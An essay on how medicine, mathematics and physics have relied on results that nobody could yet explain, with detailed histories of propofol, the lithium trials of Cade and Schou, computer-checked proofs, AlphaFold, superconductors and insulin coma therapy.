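# How Sciences Have Accepted Results That Worked Before Anyone Could Explain Them

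## What it means to rely on a result nobody can explain

An unexplained result is a treatment, theorem or prediction that people have good grounds to rely on although nobody can say why it holds. The most familiar examples come from medicine. Before an operation, an anaesthetist injects propofol, and the patient usually loses consciousness within 40 seconds. Surgeon and patient both depend on the drug, although nobody knows how it works. In the label that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved in 2022, the manufacturer writes that the mechanism, "like all general anesthetics, is poorly understood". Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for its own propofol contains the same sentence. *Windows to Consciousness*, a review of anaesthesia research, puts the number of people who receive a general anaesthetic at over 300 million a year.

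US regulators knowingly accept some drugs whose mechanism is unknown. A rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers the labelling of older drugs and requires a manufacturer that does not know how its drug acts to say so on the label, which would be pointless if regulators rejected every such drug.

### Three questions

People who argue about unexplained results often confuse three questions: whether a result works, under what conditions anyone may rely on it, and why it works. Federal regulations in the eCFR require American drug labels to address these questions under separate numbers. Clinical studies have one number, mechanism of action has another, and warnings and advice for particular groups of patients have several more.

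The propofol label shows that people can set doses and limits on a drug's use without a theory of anaesthesia. Patients up to the age of 54 needed an average of 1.99 milligrams per kilogram of body weight to lose consciousness, and older patients needed 1.66, so doctors give the elderly less. In one trial of sedation in critically ill children, 9% of the 222 who received propofol died, against 4% of the 105 who received standard sedatives. That is about 20 deaths against 4, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance, and the manufacturer concedes that the trial did not establish a cause. It still does not recommend propofol for this use until further studies are done, though it adds that intensive-care doctors routinely use it this way.

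The third question is about mechanism, or how a treatment produces its effect. Some steps may be known while others are missing. Propofol probably strengthens the action of GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells, but that alone doesn't explain why a patient feels nothing. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* traces research on the problem back to William Morton's success with ether in 1846 and still finds it unclear which molecular targets matter most. There may not be a single mechanism. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, concludes that propofol mainly restricts communication across the brain, whereas ketamine, another anaesthetic, reorganises brain activity and may leave some inner experience intact.

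On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had written with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that the release consisted of a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of computer code. Within a day independent checking programs had accepted the proof, but nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true and could not say why.

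A proof can be useful even if nobody learns a new way of thinking from it. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its verdict only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code proves the form that the test needs, so the guarantee is now unconditional. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against machine-made proofs, argues that a proof's usefulness is "effectively zero" if a graduate student cannot get a new way of thinking out of it. This is a fair complaint about the third question, but it goes too far, because the guarantee for Miller's test does not depend on anyone learning from the proof.

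### Three kinds of missing understanding

No one has a list of the steps between a drug's injection and its effect, so reading more carefully would not help. People can still compare outcomes, usually through a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets a comparison, such as a dummy pill or an older drug. If doctors chose instead, they might give the new drug to the patients most likely to recover anyway, and then credit the drug with the recoveries. Because chance assignment does not depend on who looks healthier, the two groups in a large trial differ only in the treatment, apart from differences due to luck, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be. For example, if 60 of 100 treated patients recovered and 40 of 100 in the comparison group did, a gap at least that wide would occur in about one trial in 200 if the treatment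 did nothing. The calculation doesn't depend on what the drug does in the body, so it works as well for lithium as for a drug that chemists understand completely. Lithium's mechanism in mania is still unknown, according to NDCList's *FDA Label for Lithium Carbonate*.

A proof too long to read presents a different problem, because every step is recorded. Mathematicians lack a surveyable proof, one that a competent person can read through and check as a whole. The idea goes back to Wittgenstein, and *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) stresses that he did not require a proof to be short or easy, only that people can recognise it and reproduce it. Some computer proofs are far from surveyable. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled a question about colouring the whole numbers with a proof that fills almost 200 terabytes. A program verified it, but *The Siren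 Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that no one has read it. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) generously assumes that a person can read 1,000 steps an hour. At that rate, a proof of a billion steps would take 500 years to read, working 2,000 hours a year.

Instead of reading a proof themselves, mathematicians can have it checked by a proof assistant, which is software, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel does the checking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the kernel is kept small so that people can audit it, and then they need not trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. They still need to read the statement being proved, because the kernel confirms only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, and that statement may not be the one its author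 intended. In one project on the theory of gases, human reviewers found a statement that was only trivially true, because of a flaw in how its author had defined a class of objects it referred to.

Even a proof that a person can read and check may not satisfy everyone who wants to know why the result is true. The four colour theorem concerns the colouring of maps. Two decades after its first computer proof, Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* described a newer proof and still called the result "not yet fully understood".

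Scientists also rely on predictors whose inner workings nobody can follow. AlphaFold2, a neural network built by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. *Of opaque oracles*, a philosophical paper about the system, counts such networks as opaque because their inner functioning is often unintelligible to the scientists who study them. A network's calculation is a very long series of simple steps, as the 200-terabyte proof is, but checking it would establish something different. Even if someone could work through every step of both, they would learn from the proof that the theorem was true, but from the calculation only that the program had computed this shape, not whether the protein really has it.

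Scientists therefore judge a predictor by its answers. The cleanest method is a blind test, in which the answers are known or soon will be, but are hidden from whoever is tested. For example, laboratories measure the shapes of some proteins and withhold the results, competitors submit predictions, and the organisers compare the two. If the answers were public, a system that had simply stored them would score as well as one that could work out new ones. A good score supports reliance within the tested range, meaning the conditions under which a result has been shown to hold, but is little help outside it. Theorems are easier to rely on in this respect because they state the conditions under which they hold.

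### Epistemic opacity

Most of this literature uses the term "epistemically opaque" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it, roughly, everything that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which run through so many operations so quickly that no person or group can examine and justify every one.

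The definition is relative to a person and a time, so a result can become less opaque. Five days after Alpöge's release, according to Fukui, there was a rewritten version of about 113,000 lines, roughly 1/150 the length of the original, and people had begun to write guides to it. The word "all" also makes the definition very demanding, since hardly anyone who uses a telescope or a bank knows every relevant element of how it works. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense. He treats most opacity as a practical matter, a trade-off between the value of an answer and the effort of watching how it came about. That seems right, and it means that opacity alone cannot be a reason to refuse a result, because people would then have to refuse nearly everything.

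Durán's *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* reproduces a passage in which Humphreys agreed with critics that his definitions of opacity also fit processes outside computing, such as the workings of scientific instruments. One concept may therefore cover a drug, a proof and a neural network, but the remedy differs in each case. In 2004 Humphreys had argued that the underlying problem in computing was speed, and that a human could in principle inspect each step if the calculation were slowed down enough. This accounts well for the unreadable proof. It doesn't apply to the drug, because nobody has the steps to inspect, and it leaves out something important about the neural network. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would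 find turbulence or temperature in it. A network's inner numbers pose much the same problem, which Humphreys separately named representational opacity in later work.

### Intellectual debt

Humphreys's definition applies to one process and one person. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain is more worried about what happens to a whole society that keeps accepting answers first and leaving the explanations for later. He calls the accumulated shortfall intellectual debt, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers run up when they patch a system hastily and leave the tangle for someone else. As with money, borrowing can be sensible. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its action was unknown, and some debts do get paid. His example is aspirin, discovered in 1897 and explained, by his dating, in 1995. (The pharmacologist John Vane had found a large part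 of the answer by 1971.)

Zittrain expects three problems. The most immediate is that without a theory, it is hard to predict how a result will hold up in unusual situations. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person would see no change, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Nobody could have predicted this weakness from the system's excellent record on ordinary photographs.

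Another problem is that unexplained systems can act on one another. Zittrain gives the example of a used biology book that two Amazon sellers were offering for over 1.7 million dollars. One seller's software set its price each day at 99.83% of the other's, while the other's set its own at 127.059% of the first. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised the price by almost 27% per round, which would take a 50-dollar book past 1.7 million in about six weeks. Drugs can interact badly too, and Zittrain writes that the number of tests needed must grow exponentially as unexplained drugs multiply. That holds if any combination might matter, since 20 drugs make over a million combinations, but it is too strong for pairs, of which 20 drugs make only 190.

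Zittrain worries most about a slower harm. Companies hold much of the data and many of the systems, and they may be content with answers that lack a theory. Academics who would want to explain those answers may never see them, and fewer will try if funders come to reward answers alone. He proposes a kind of public balance sheet that records where society depends on unexplained answers, with the data and algorithms behind the widely used ones open to researchers.

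One of Zittrain's arguments is weaker than the rest because it confuses why a result holds with whether it holds. He suggests that answers without theory may not be answers at all, because a large enough dataset always contains meaningless patterns, such as the near-perfect match between margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine. That danger is real, but the margarine finding has not been tested, and a randomised trial or a blind test can expose a spurious pattern without a theory.

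### The main cases

| Case | First use or first proof | Decisive test | State of the explanation today |
|---|---|---|---|
| General anaesthesia | 1842, with ether | Public operations in 1846; clinical trials for modern drugs | Many molecular targets known; unclear which matter most (*Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*) |
| Lithium for mania | 1949, in modern psychiatry | Placebo-controlled trials from 1954 | Specific mechanism unknown (NDCList) |
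| Four colour theorem | 1976, by computer | Full check in the proof assistant Coq, 2005 | "Not yet fully understood" in 1998 (Thomas) |
| Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres | 1998 | Full check by proof assistant, completed in 2014 | About 250 pages that people can read, plus three gigabytes of computation that they cannot |
| AlphaFold2 | 2020 | Blind test against unpublished protein structures, 2020 | Nobody can follow how the network reaches a given shape |
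| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Several independent kernels, within a day | First guides for human readers, still incomplete (Fukui) |

The people who came to rely on these results had to establish that a result was real, limit its use to conditions in which it was safe, check it some other way where nobody could inspect it by hand, and look for an explanation. They typically worked in that order, though not always, and in most of the cases in the table the search for an explanation is still going on. Lithium shows the first step most clearly.

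## Showing that an unexplained effect is real

In March 1948 the psychiatrist John Cade began giving lithium salts to a patient with mania at a veterans' hospital near Melbourne. Mania is a state of extreme excitement and restlessness that can last for months, and the man had been ill on and off for three decades. By the end of June he was well enough to go on leave. Most people with mania also have periods of severe depression. Psychiatrists then called the combination manic-depressive illness, and it is now called bipolar disorder.

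Cade had arrived at lithium through a mistaken theory. He believed that mania came from an excess of some substance that the body normally produces, so he injected patients' urine into guinea pigs to look for a poison. He came to suspect uric acid, which dissolves poorly, so he used its lithium salt, as the article *John Cade* explains. When he later injected lithium carbonate, the animals became lethargic. He then swallowed lithium himself without ill effect and tried it on patients. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the ideas behind this "completely false". He adds that injecting lithium into a rodent's abdomen causes painful ulcers, which would make any animal move less.

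The theory therefore does not support the result, and the case for lithium in 1949 rested on what happened to the patients. Schioldann's *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry* reports that Cade treated ten people with mania, six with schizophrenia and three with depression. All ten manic patients improved within days or a couple of weeks. Three of the schizophrenic patients became calmer but were otherwise no better, and the depressed patients did not change.

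Cade's report on lithium is better evidence than a collection of anecdotes for two reasons. First, manic patients who stopped taking lithium became ill again. The first patient stopped around Christmas 1948, was back in hospital on 20 January, and recovered within three weeks of restarting. Second, Cade saw little benefit in patients with other illnesses, although he had the same hopes for them. But mania also ends without treatment, sometimes quickly. Cade chose the patients, knew what they were taking and judged the results himself, and he had no placebo group.

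### Poisoning and the measurement of dose

The first patient died in May 1950. Blackwell writes in *The Final Story of Lithium* that the coroner attributed the death to pneumonia following lithium poisoning, but that Cade told audiences for the rest of his life that the man had fully recovered. Cade banned lithium for several years at the next hospital he ran. Another Australian doctor, E. L. Roberts, lost one of his two patients and warned in print that the effective dose was "dangerously close to the lethal dose". Meanwhile, heart patients in the United States were using lithium chloride in place of table salt, and some of them died. According to *Lithium in mania and depression*, these deaths gave the drug "a sinister reputation" almost as soon as Cade had published.

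An effective drug may still be abandoned if doctors cannot give it without killing patients. For lithium, the solution was to measure its level in the blood. In 1951 Charles Noack and Edward Trautner in Melbourne described more than 100 patients whose levels they had followed with a flame photometer, an instrument that burns a sample and measures the light an element gives off. They confirmed the effect in mania and, according to Schioldann, had no serious poisonings. Cade said that a good clinician did not need the machine. The measurement became practical for ordinary clinics only with a commercial photometer, which *A Brief History of Lithium Treatment in Psychiatry* (Ruffalo, 2017) dates to 1958.

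### Schou's trial of 1954

Noack and Trautner's paper reached Mogens Schou, a young psychiatrist at the Risskov hospital in Denmark. Schou later wrote in *My journey with lithium* that he had thought the Australian studies "insufficiently stringent". He designed a trial that was partly open and partly randomised. His colleagues chose and observed the patients. Schou never saw the patients, but rolled a die to decide who got lithium and who got a placebo. The randomised part was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the doctors who assessed them knew which treatment they were getting. The treatment switched every 14 days, so a patient whose mania subsided with lithium and returned with the placebo served as their own comparison.

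Lees reports in *Lithium* that, of 38 manic patients, 14 clearly improved, 18 possibly improved and six did not. The middle group is large because the doctors could not rule out a natural recovery in some of these patients and saw only a modest benefit in the others.

Schou overstated the result when he recalled that the trial "fully confirmed" the effect. Only 37% of the patients clearly improved, and he had mixed open cases with blind ones. In 1970 two American critics, Shull and Sapira, called the study unacceptable, partly because of this mixing and partly because its design did not allow a meaningful statistical analysis. Still, it was among the first randomised trials in psychiatry, and it made luck a less likely explanation for the patients' improvement. In 1963 Ronald Maggs, at a hospital in Sussex, compared lithium with a placebo again and also found it useful in acute mania.

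### The claim that lithium prevents relapse

By then Schou and others had noticed that a few patients who kept taking lithium after they recovered seemed to stop having new episodes of depression as well as mania. This was more surprising, because psychiatrists knew of no other drug that did it. Preventing episodes is also much harder to show than calming a manic patient, because a doctor who sees someone stay well for a year has to know whether they would have stayed well without the drug.

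Schou and another Danish psychiatrist, Poul Christian Baastrup, published their evidence in 1967. In a study that ran for six and a half years, they compared how often 88 patients fell ill before and during lithium treatment. To qualify, a patient needed at least two episodes in the past year, or at least one a year for the past two years. Before treatment, 40% of the patients had attempted suicide. The frequency of episodes fell by 87% when lithium began. Most of the relapses were in patients who had stopped taking it or whose illness was not typical.

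In 1968 Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd of the Maudsley Hospital in London attacked the study in *The Lancet*, in a paper titled "Prophylactic lithium: another therapeutic myth?" ("Prophylactic" means preventive.) Their colleagues had recently shown that insulin coma therapy, a treatment for schizophrenia, worked no better than a placebo, so they had reason to distrust enthusiasm. Most of their criticisms of the study's design were sound.

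The most obvious problem was that Baastrup and Schou had no comparison group. All 88 patients took lithium, so anything else that changed when treatment began, such as closer attention from a dedicated doctor, could have contributed to the improvement. The patients' illnesses also differed in kind, length and severity, so an average over the group does not show who benefits.

The study was also not blind. Someone has to decide whether a bad fortnight counts as a relapse, and a doctor who believes in a drug may decide differently. Blackwell had evidence that this mattered from his survey of another group of psychiatric drugs, which he describes in *The Lithium Controversy*. The prescriber was the strongest influence on how patients did. Doctors who used the drugs as a first choice got better results than those who turned to them reluctantly, though the reluctant doctors probably also had harder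 cases. Baastrup and Schou replied that most of their patients were living at home, and that family doctors, over whom they had no influence, decided when a relapse had occurred. This weakens the objection, but the family doctors presumably knew about the lithium too.

The most interesting objection, which Malcolm Lader also made in *The Lancet*, was regression to the mean. If researchers pick people who have recently been unusually ill, those people will tend to be less ill afterwards, even without treatment. If 1,000 people each have one episode a year on average, at random times, about 264 of them will have two or more in any given year. Those 264 will average 2.4 episodes that year and one the next, a drop of 58%. If the usual rate is one episode every four years, the same selection produces a drop of 88%, slightly more than Baastrup and Schou found.

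So the size of the drop could not settle the matter, and the argument depended on how often such patients fall ill without treatment. The critics cited 13 patients whose episodes had become rarer with time. *The Lithium Controversy*, a reply to Blackwell by Schou's collaborators Grof and Angst, cites larger samples in which untreated patients went on relapsing about as often as before. Paul Grof later concluded, in Grof and Schioldann's *Turning point*, that a before-and-after comparison needs more than about 100 patients because the illness is so erratic. This is a good answer to a sample of 13, but it also slightly weakens the 1967 study, which had 88 patients. A later joint study by Grof, Schou and others had about 250.

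Blackwell also says he and Shepherd applied Schou's method to 13 patients taking imipramine, an antidepressant, and got results comparable to those for lithium. Grof believes these are the same 13 people. If Blackwell is right, either imipramine also prevented relapses or the method could make almost any drug look effective, but 13 patients were too few to tell which.

Some of the attack was personal. Schou's younger brother had suffered a depression every spring for many years until Schou put him on lithium, and Schou had said so in a lecture. Shepherd took this as a sign of bias and called him "an enthusiastic advocate". Some people at the Maudsley hinted, falsely, that Schou himself was manic-depressive and taking lithium. Schou accepted that an author's motives may make readers more critical, but didn't think they were a reason to reject the data. That seems right, because an enthusiast's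 motives are a good reason to ask for a blind trial but matter much less once there is one.

### The placebo trial of 1970

Schou and his colleagues hesitated to run such a trial because they already believed that lithium worked. Half the patients would have to give up a drug that had, in their doctors' view, kept them out of hospital and perhaps alive. Grof had followed some of his patients for up to six years without managing to stop their episodes, and he found it "unimaginable" to ask them to go back to having them. Schou thought of his brother, and wondered whether the interests of patients in other hospitals and countries could outweigh those of his own patients.

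The objection to a placebo trial depended on how confident doctors had reason to be that lithium worked. If lithium prevented relapse, giving patients a placebo would harm them, but if it did not, thousands would take a poisonous drug for years without benefit. The doctors' certainty came from the same unblinded observations that the critics disputed, so it could not by itself show that a placebo was unethical. Patients given a placebo still risked relapse, so Schou looked for a design that exposed as few people as possible to that risk.

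Schou and Baastrup took 84 patients who had been on lithium for at least a year and randomly assigned them to continue or switch to a placebo. The doctors assessing the patients did not know who was taking which. If a patient relapsed, outsiders who knew the assignments could put that patient back on lithium without telling the assessors what the patient had been taking, so nobody on the placebo had to go through more than one relapse. The researchers also used sequential analysis, checking the results as they arrived and stopping once the difference was too large to put down to chance. They stopped in under six months. The Declaration of Helsinki, a code of research ethics that the World Medical Association adopted in 1964, had already called for informed consent, though Schou writes that the concept "did not yet exist".

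| Patients | Relapsed on lithium | Relapsed on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Depression only | 0 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Mania and depression | 0 of 28 | 12 of 22 |

All 21 relapses occurred in people taking the placebo. If lithium had made no difference, all nine relapses in the first group would have occurred in people taking the placebo in about one in 2,200 trials, and all 12 in the second group in about one in 190,000.

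This design answered the main objections of 1968. It had a comparison group and blind assessors, and regression to the mean would have affected both groups equally. Schou and Baastrup also calculated the monthly rate of first relapse as 14% before lithium, under 2% while taking it and 16% after stopping. At 16% a month, nearly nine patients in ten would relapse within a year, so these were not people who usually fell ill every four years. Patients who came off lithium openly relapsed about as fast as those who came off it blind, which suggests that the assessors' hopes had not distorted the earlier study much.

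Critics could still object that patients who stop a drug after a year may relapse because they stopped, as people who give up sleeping pills often sleep badly for a while. The trial would then show dependence on lithium rather than protection by it. Blackwell has pressed this objection, which is a fair one against any trial that works by withdrawal. Schou and Baastrup answered that a withdrawal effect should be strongest in the first month, whereas their patients relapsed at the same rate in each of the five months. Schou adds that trials without withdrawal led to the same result. In *Current status of lithium therapy in affective disorders*, he reports that fewer patients relapsed on lithium than on the placebo in all eight double-blind trials of prevention done by the mid-1970s. In *Prophylactic Efficacy of Lithium Carbonate in Manic-Depressive Illness* (1973), an 18-hospital study, 205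 patients took lithium or a placebo for two years after discharge, again with fewer relapses on lithium.

Schou's survey also contains some of the best evidence that blind trials were worth the trouble. Two early studies had suggested that lithium relieved premenstrual distress, but when other researchers tested it under double-blind conditions, it did no better than a placebo. It also failed in severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Nobody could have told from the early impressions of lithium alone that they were right about manic-depressive illness but wrong about premenstrual distress.

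The 1970 result is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Everyone in the trial had already taken lithium for a year or more, so people it did not suit had probably already stopped taking it, and a relapse rate of zero could not be expected elsewhere. Blackwell emphasises an American trial of 1984 in which treatment succeeded for only a quarter to a third of the patients. Grof and Angst object that psychiatrists had by then broadened the diagnosis to include many people who did not have the classic illness. Both points are plausible and compatible. Lithium prevents relapse, but how often it does so depends a good deal on who takes it.

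### Whether the attack was useful

Lithium's defenders Grof and Angst think the criticism was mistaken, but they call it an "invaluable service" because it forced the blind trial that regulators wanted. In Grof and Schioldann, Grof recalls that when he first met Blackwell, Blackwell readily conceded that his own conclusions had been unjustified. Blackwell has since written that Schou "was, after all, correct", but Grof never heard Shepherd admit a mistake.

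Other accounts of the episode are more critical. According to *The history of lithium therapy*, the Maudsley group "almost derailed" lithium. Lees writes that British psychiatrists underused the drug until the mid-1970s, partly because of the dispute, and that the long delay in accepting it led to many unnecessary suicides.

These verdicts can be reconciled. Blackwell and Shepherd were right that the 1967 study could not rule out regression to the mean or biased judgement, but wrong to suggest that this made the effect a myth. The blind trial took less than six months once Schou decided to run it, and he published it about two years after the attack. He admitted that if he had used a double-blind design from the beginning, "matters might have taken a different turn". But Grof and Angst probably give Blackwell too much credit when they wonder whether lithium would be in use at all without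 him. As Ruffalo notes, France had registered a lithium salt in 1961, England in 1966 and Germany in 1967, all before the trial.

The United States was slower. In the 1960s many American psychiatrists prescribed lithium without the permits they needed for an unapproved drug, and one of them, Paul Blachly, announced that he would continue whatever the regulator decided. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, making the United States the 50th country to do so. It did not approve lithium for preventing mania until 1975, after further trials.

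### Evidence of effect without a mechanism

The FDA's standard was then quite new. Until 1962, American law required a manufacturer to show only that a new drug was safe. After the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which also required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and it does not require the manufacturer to explain the effect.

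For a long time the FDA took this to mean at least two trials, and Belmaker describes the test for a new drug as superiority to a placebo in at least two large ones. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug will look better than a placebo in about one trial in 40, but it will do so in both of two independent trials only about once in 1,600 times. Since 1997 the law has also allowed the agency to accept a single trial with confirmatory evidence. Belmaker points out that the new drug need not be any better than existing treatments.

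Soon after his attack on lithium, Blackwell moved to an American drug company that had to meet the same standard. It had to prove that Frenquel, which it sold as a remedy for hallucinations, worked, or else withdraw it. Patients and doctors protested that they could not live without it. Blackwell visited one of the doctors in New York and watched a furious woman grow calm almost as soon as the injection began. He thought suggestion or a passing mood was a more likely explanation than the drug, and the FDA was not persuaded by testimonials. Frenquel's supporters were probably as sincere as lithium's, but only lithium passed a blind trial.

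A plausible mechanism would have been poor evidence that lithium worked, since the one Cade had was false. A regulator that required a correct mechanism would have had to refuse lithium in 1970 and would still have to refuse it now, because nobody has established how it acts.

The number of drugs that work without a known explanation depends on what one counts. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, began from estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target, meaning the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. They then used software to predict targets from the drugs' chemical structures and searched the literature for confirmation. Most of the missing targets had already been published. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs still had no known target, and the number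 among drugs in use worldwide fell from 352 to 44. Later surveys have mostly counted known targets rather than drugs without one. For example, Santos and colleagues (2017), in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*, linked 1,578 approved drugs to 893 molecules in people and microbes.

The 7% was therefore too high, but the smaller figure can understate how many drugs are unexplained, because knowing a drug's target explains only one step in how it works. Lithium acts on several known molecules, but researchers still cannot say which of them, if any, accounts for its effect on mania. A count of drugs without known targets would leave out drugs like lithium, even though their effects are unexplained.

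### Superconductors

Physicists can sometimes settle whether an unexplained effect is real within months. A superconductor is a material that carries electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough. In 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was 23 kelvin, or −250 °C, and many physicists thought that the accepted 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported that a ceramic containing lanthanum, barium and copper began to lose its resistance at about 35 kelvin. Like Cade, they had been following their own idea about the cause, which most physicists do not accept as the explanation.

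Bednorz and Müller called their result only "possible" superconductivity because a faulty electrical contact or an ordinary change in the material can also make resistance seem to vanish. A better test is the Meissner effect, in which a superconductor pushes out the magnetic field inside it as it cools past its critical temperature. A hypothetical metal that merely had no resistance would trap whatever field it already contained. Bednorz and Müller later found the Meissner effect in their ceramic, and a group in Tokyo had also found it before the end of 1986. Early in 1987, American physicists made a related material that worked at 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen, so laboratories everywhere could check the result. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October. Forty years after their discovery, physicists still have no agreed theory of how these materials work.

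Showing that lithium's effect was real took two decades because patients are harder to test than ceramics, not because psychiatrists were less careful. Patients can get better without treatment, they can respond to the hopes of the person assessing them, and withdrawing a drug to see whether they relapse raises ethical problems that warming a ceramic does not. Most importantly, psychiatry has no equivalent of the Meissner effect. A doctor who sees one patient stay well on lithium cannot tell whether the drug or luck is responsible, so researchers need groups of patients, random assignment and statistics.

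The same physical tests can expose a false result just as quickly. In July 2023 a group of South Korean researchers announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and up to 127 °C. They showed a sharp fall in resistance near 104 °C and a video of a flake partly lifting off a magnet. They also proposed that copper atoms made the compound superconduct by slightly shrinking the crystal, and a theorist in California soon calculated that its electrons had a pattern often associated with superconductivity. LK-99 had more theory behind it than the superconducting ceramics discovered in 1986.

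The claim that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor lasted about three weeks. Physicists in Beijing found that their flakes tilted over a magnet because they were weakly magnetic in the same way as iron. Others traced the fall in resistance to an impurity left over from the synthesis, copper sulphide, whose structure changes at about 104 °C. Then a team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew crystals of the compound without the impurity. The crystals were purple and transparent, and they barely conducted electricity.

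## Accepting what fails and refusing what works

LK-99 failed so quickly that nobody came to depend on it. Some medical treatments failed only after doctors had used them for decades, and people who cite precedents for relying on unexplained results seldom mention those treatments. Lithium and anaesthesia come to mind because they lasted. Suppose doctors adopt 100 treatments on similar evidence and 40 turn out to be useless. A historian who draws examples only from the other 60 will conclude that such evidence is always reliable.

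### How often accepted practices fail

To correct for this, researchers can start with practices that doctors had already adopted and look at how those practices did in later tests. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice did no better than a lesser treatment, which the paper calls a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

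Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. They report this as 13%, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed because nobody had adopted them yet. Of the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals. Many of the failed practices had sounded sensible. For example, paramedics tire during chest compressions, so engineers built a machine to do the job. With the machine, 3.1% of patients left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% when paramedics used their hands.

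Neither percentage is the failure rate of medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and journals may prefer surprising results. Kacew, Haslam and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices*, overlook this when they write that 40% of widely adopted practices were reversed. That figure covers only practices that someone tested. Their own count is better because it starts from a full list, the 224 new practices that American health agencies recommended during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found randomised trials of only 72, and 25 of those (35%) showed no benefit. The failure rate for the whole list could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if every untested practice worked, to 79%, if none did.

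A reversal can also be mistaken. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count breast screening for women in their forties as a reversal, based on a trial with 160,921 participants. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower among the women offered screening, but the result was statistically compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. This was weak evidence of a benefit, not evidence that screening had no benefit. In their final results, published in 2020, the investigators reported a statistically significant 25% reduction over the first ten years.

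Even so, between a quarter and two fifths of the established practices in these journals failed when someone tested them properly, so it is hard to argue that a practice must work because doctors have long used it.

### Insulin coma therapy

Insulin lowers blood sugar, and a large enough dose puts a person into a coma. Around 1930 Manfred Sakel, a young Austrian doctor in Berlin, was using insulin to ease morphine addicts' withdrawal symptoms. According to *Tattersall's Tales* (Tattersall, 2009), he sometimes gave too much, and the patients who fell into a coma seemed to do even better. In 1933, in Vienna, he began deliberately inducing comas in people with schizophrenia.

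A typical course consisted of about 30 insulin comas, one each morning except Sundays. Freudenthal and Moncrieff (2021), in *'A landmark in psychiatric progress'?*, write that patients lay unconscious or semi-conscious for around three hours until staff gave them sugar. Estimates of the death rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.5%. Sakel reported that of his first patients, over 100 people who had recently fallen ill, 88% improved and 70% recovered fully. By the end of the 1930s nearly every psychiatric hospital in England and the United States had an insulin unit, and the treatment remained standard until the late 1950s.

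The evidence for insulin comas looked stronger than Cade's evidence for lithium, because some of it included a comparison group. One Canadian hospital discharged 82% of 108 patients who had insulin comas, compared with 47% of 322 patients it had treated in the five years before it began using the treatment. A British unit reported 88% compared with 48%.

The choice of patients probably explains much of this. People with schizophrenia often improved without treatment early in the illness but rarely did so later, and doctors preferred to give insulin early. *Insulin Therapy of Schizophrenia in the Elgin State Hospital*, a report on 315 patients, gives a recovery rate of 72% for those ill for less than seven months and 10% for those ill for more than 18 months. A hospital could therefore greatly change its success rate by changing whom it treated. A British textbook had already pointed out that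 Sakel's patients came from an outpatient clinic and were more likely to recover than people in a mental hospital.

Insulin patients also received far more care. Harold Bourne, a junior doctor at a large mental hospital in Surrey, estimated that they had 50 to 100 times as much attention as other patients. They lived in quiet, well-equipped units, with nurses who thought of themselves as an elite and expected them to recover. The doctors who gave the treatment often decided who was well enough to go home, so their enthusiasm alone could raise the discharge rate. A withdrawn and suspicious patient would often wake from the coma friendly and lucid for a while, and it was natural for doctors who saw this every day to take it for the beginning of a cure.

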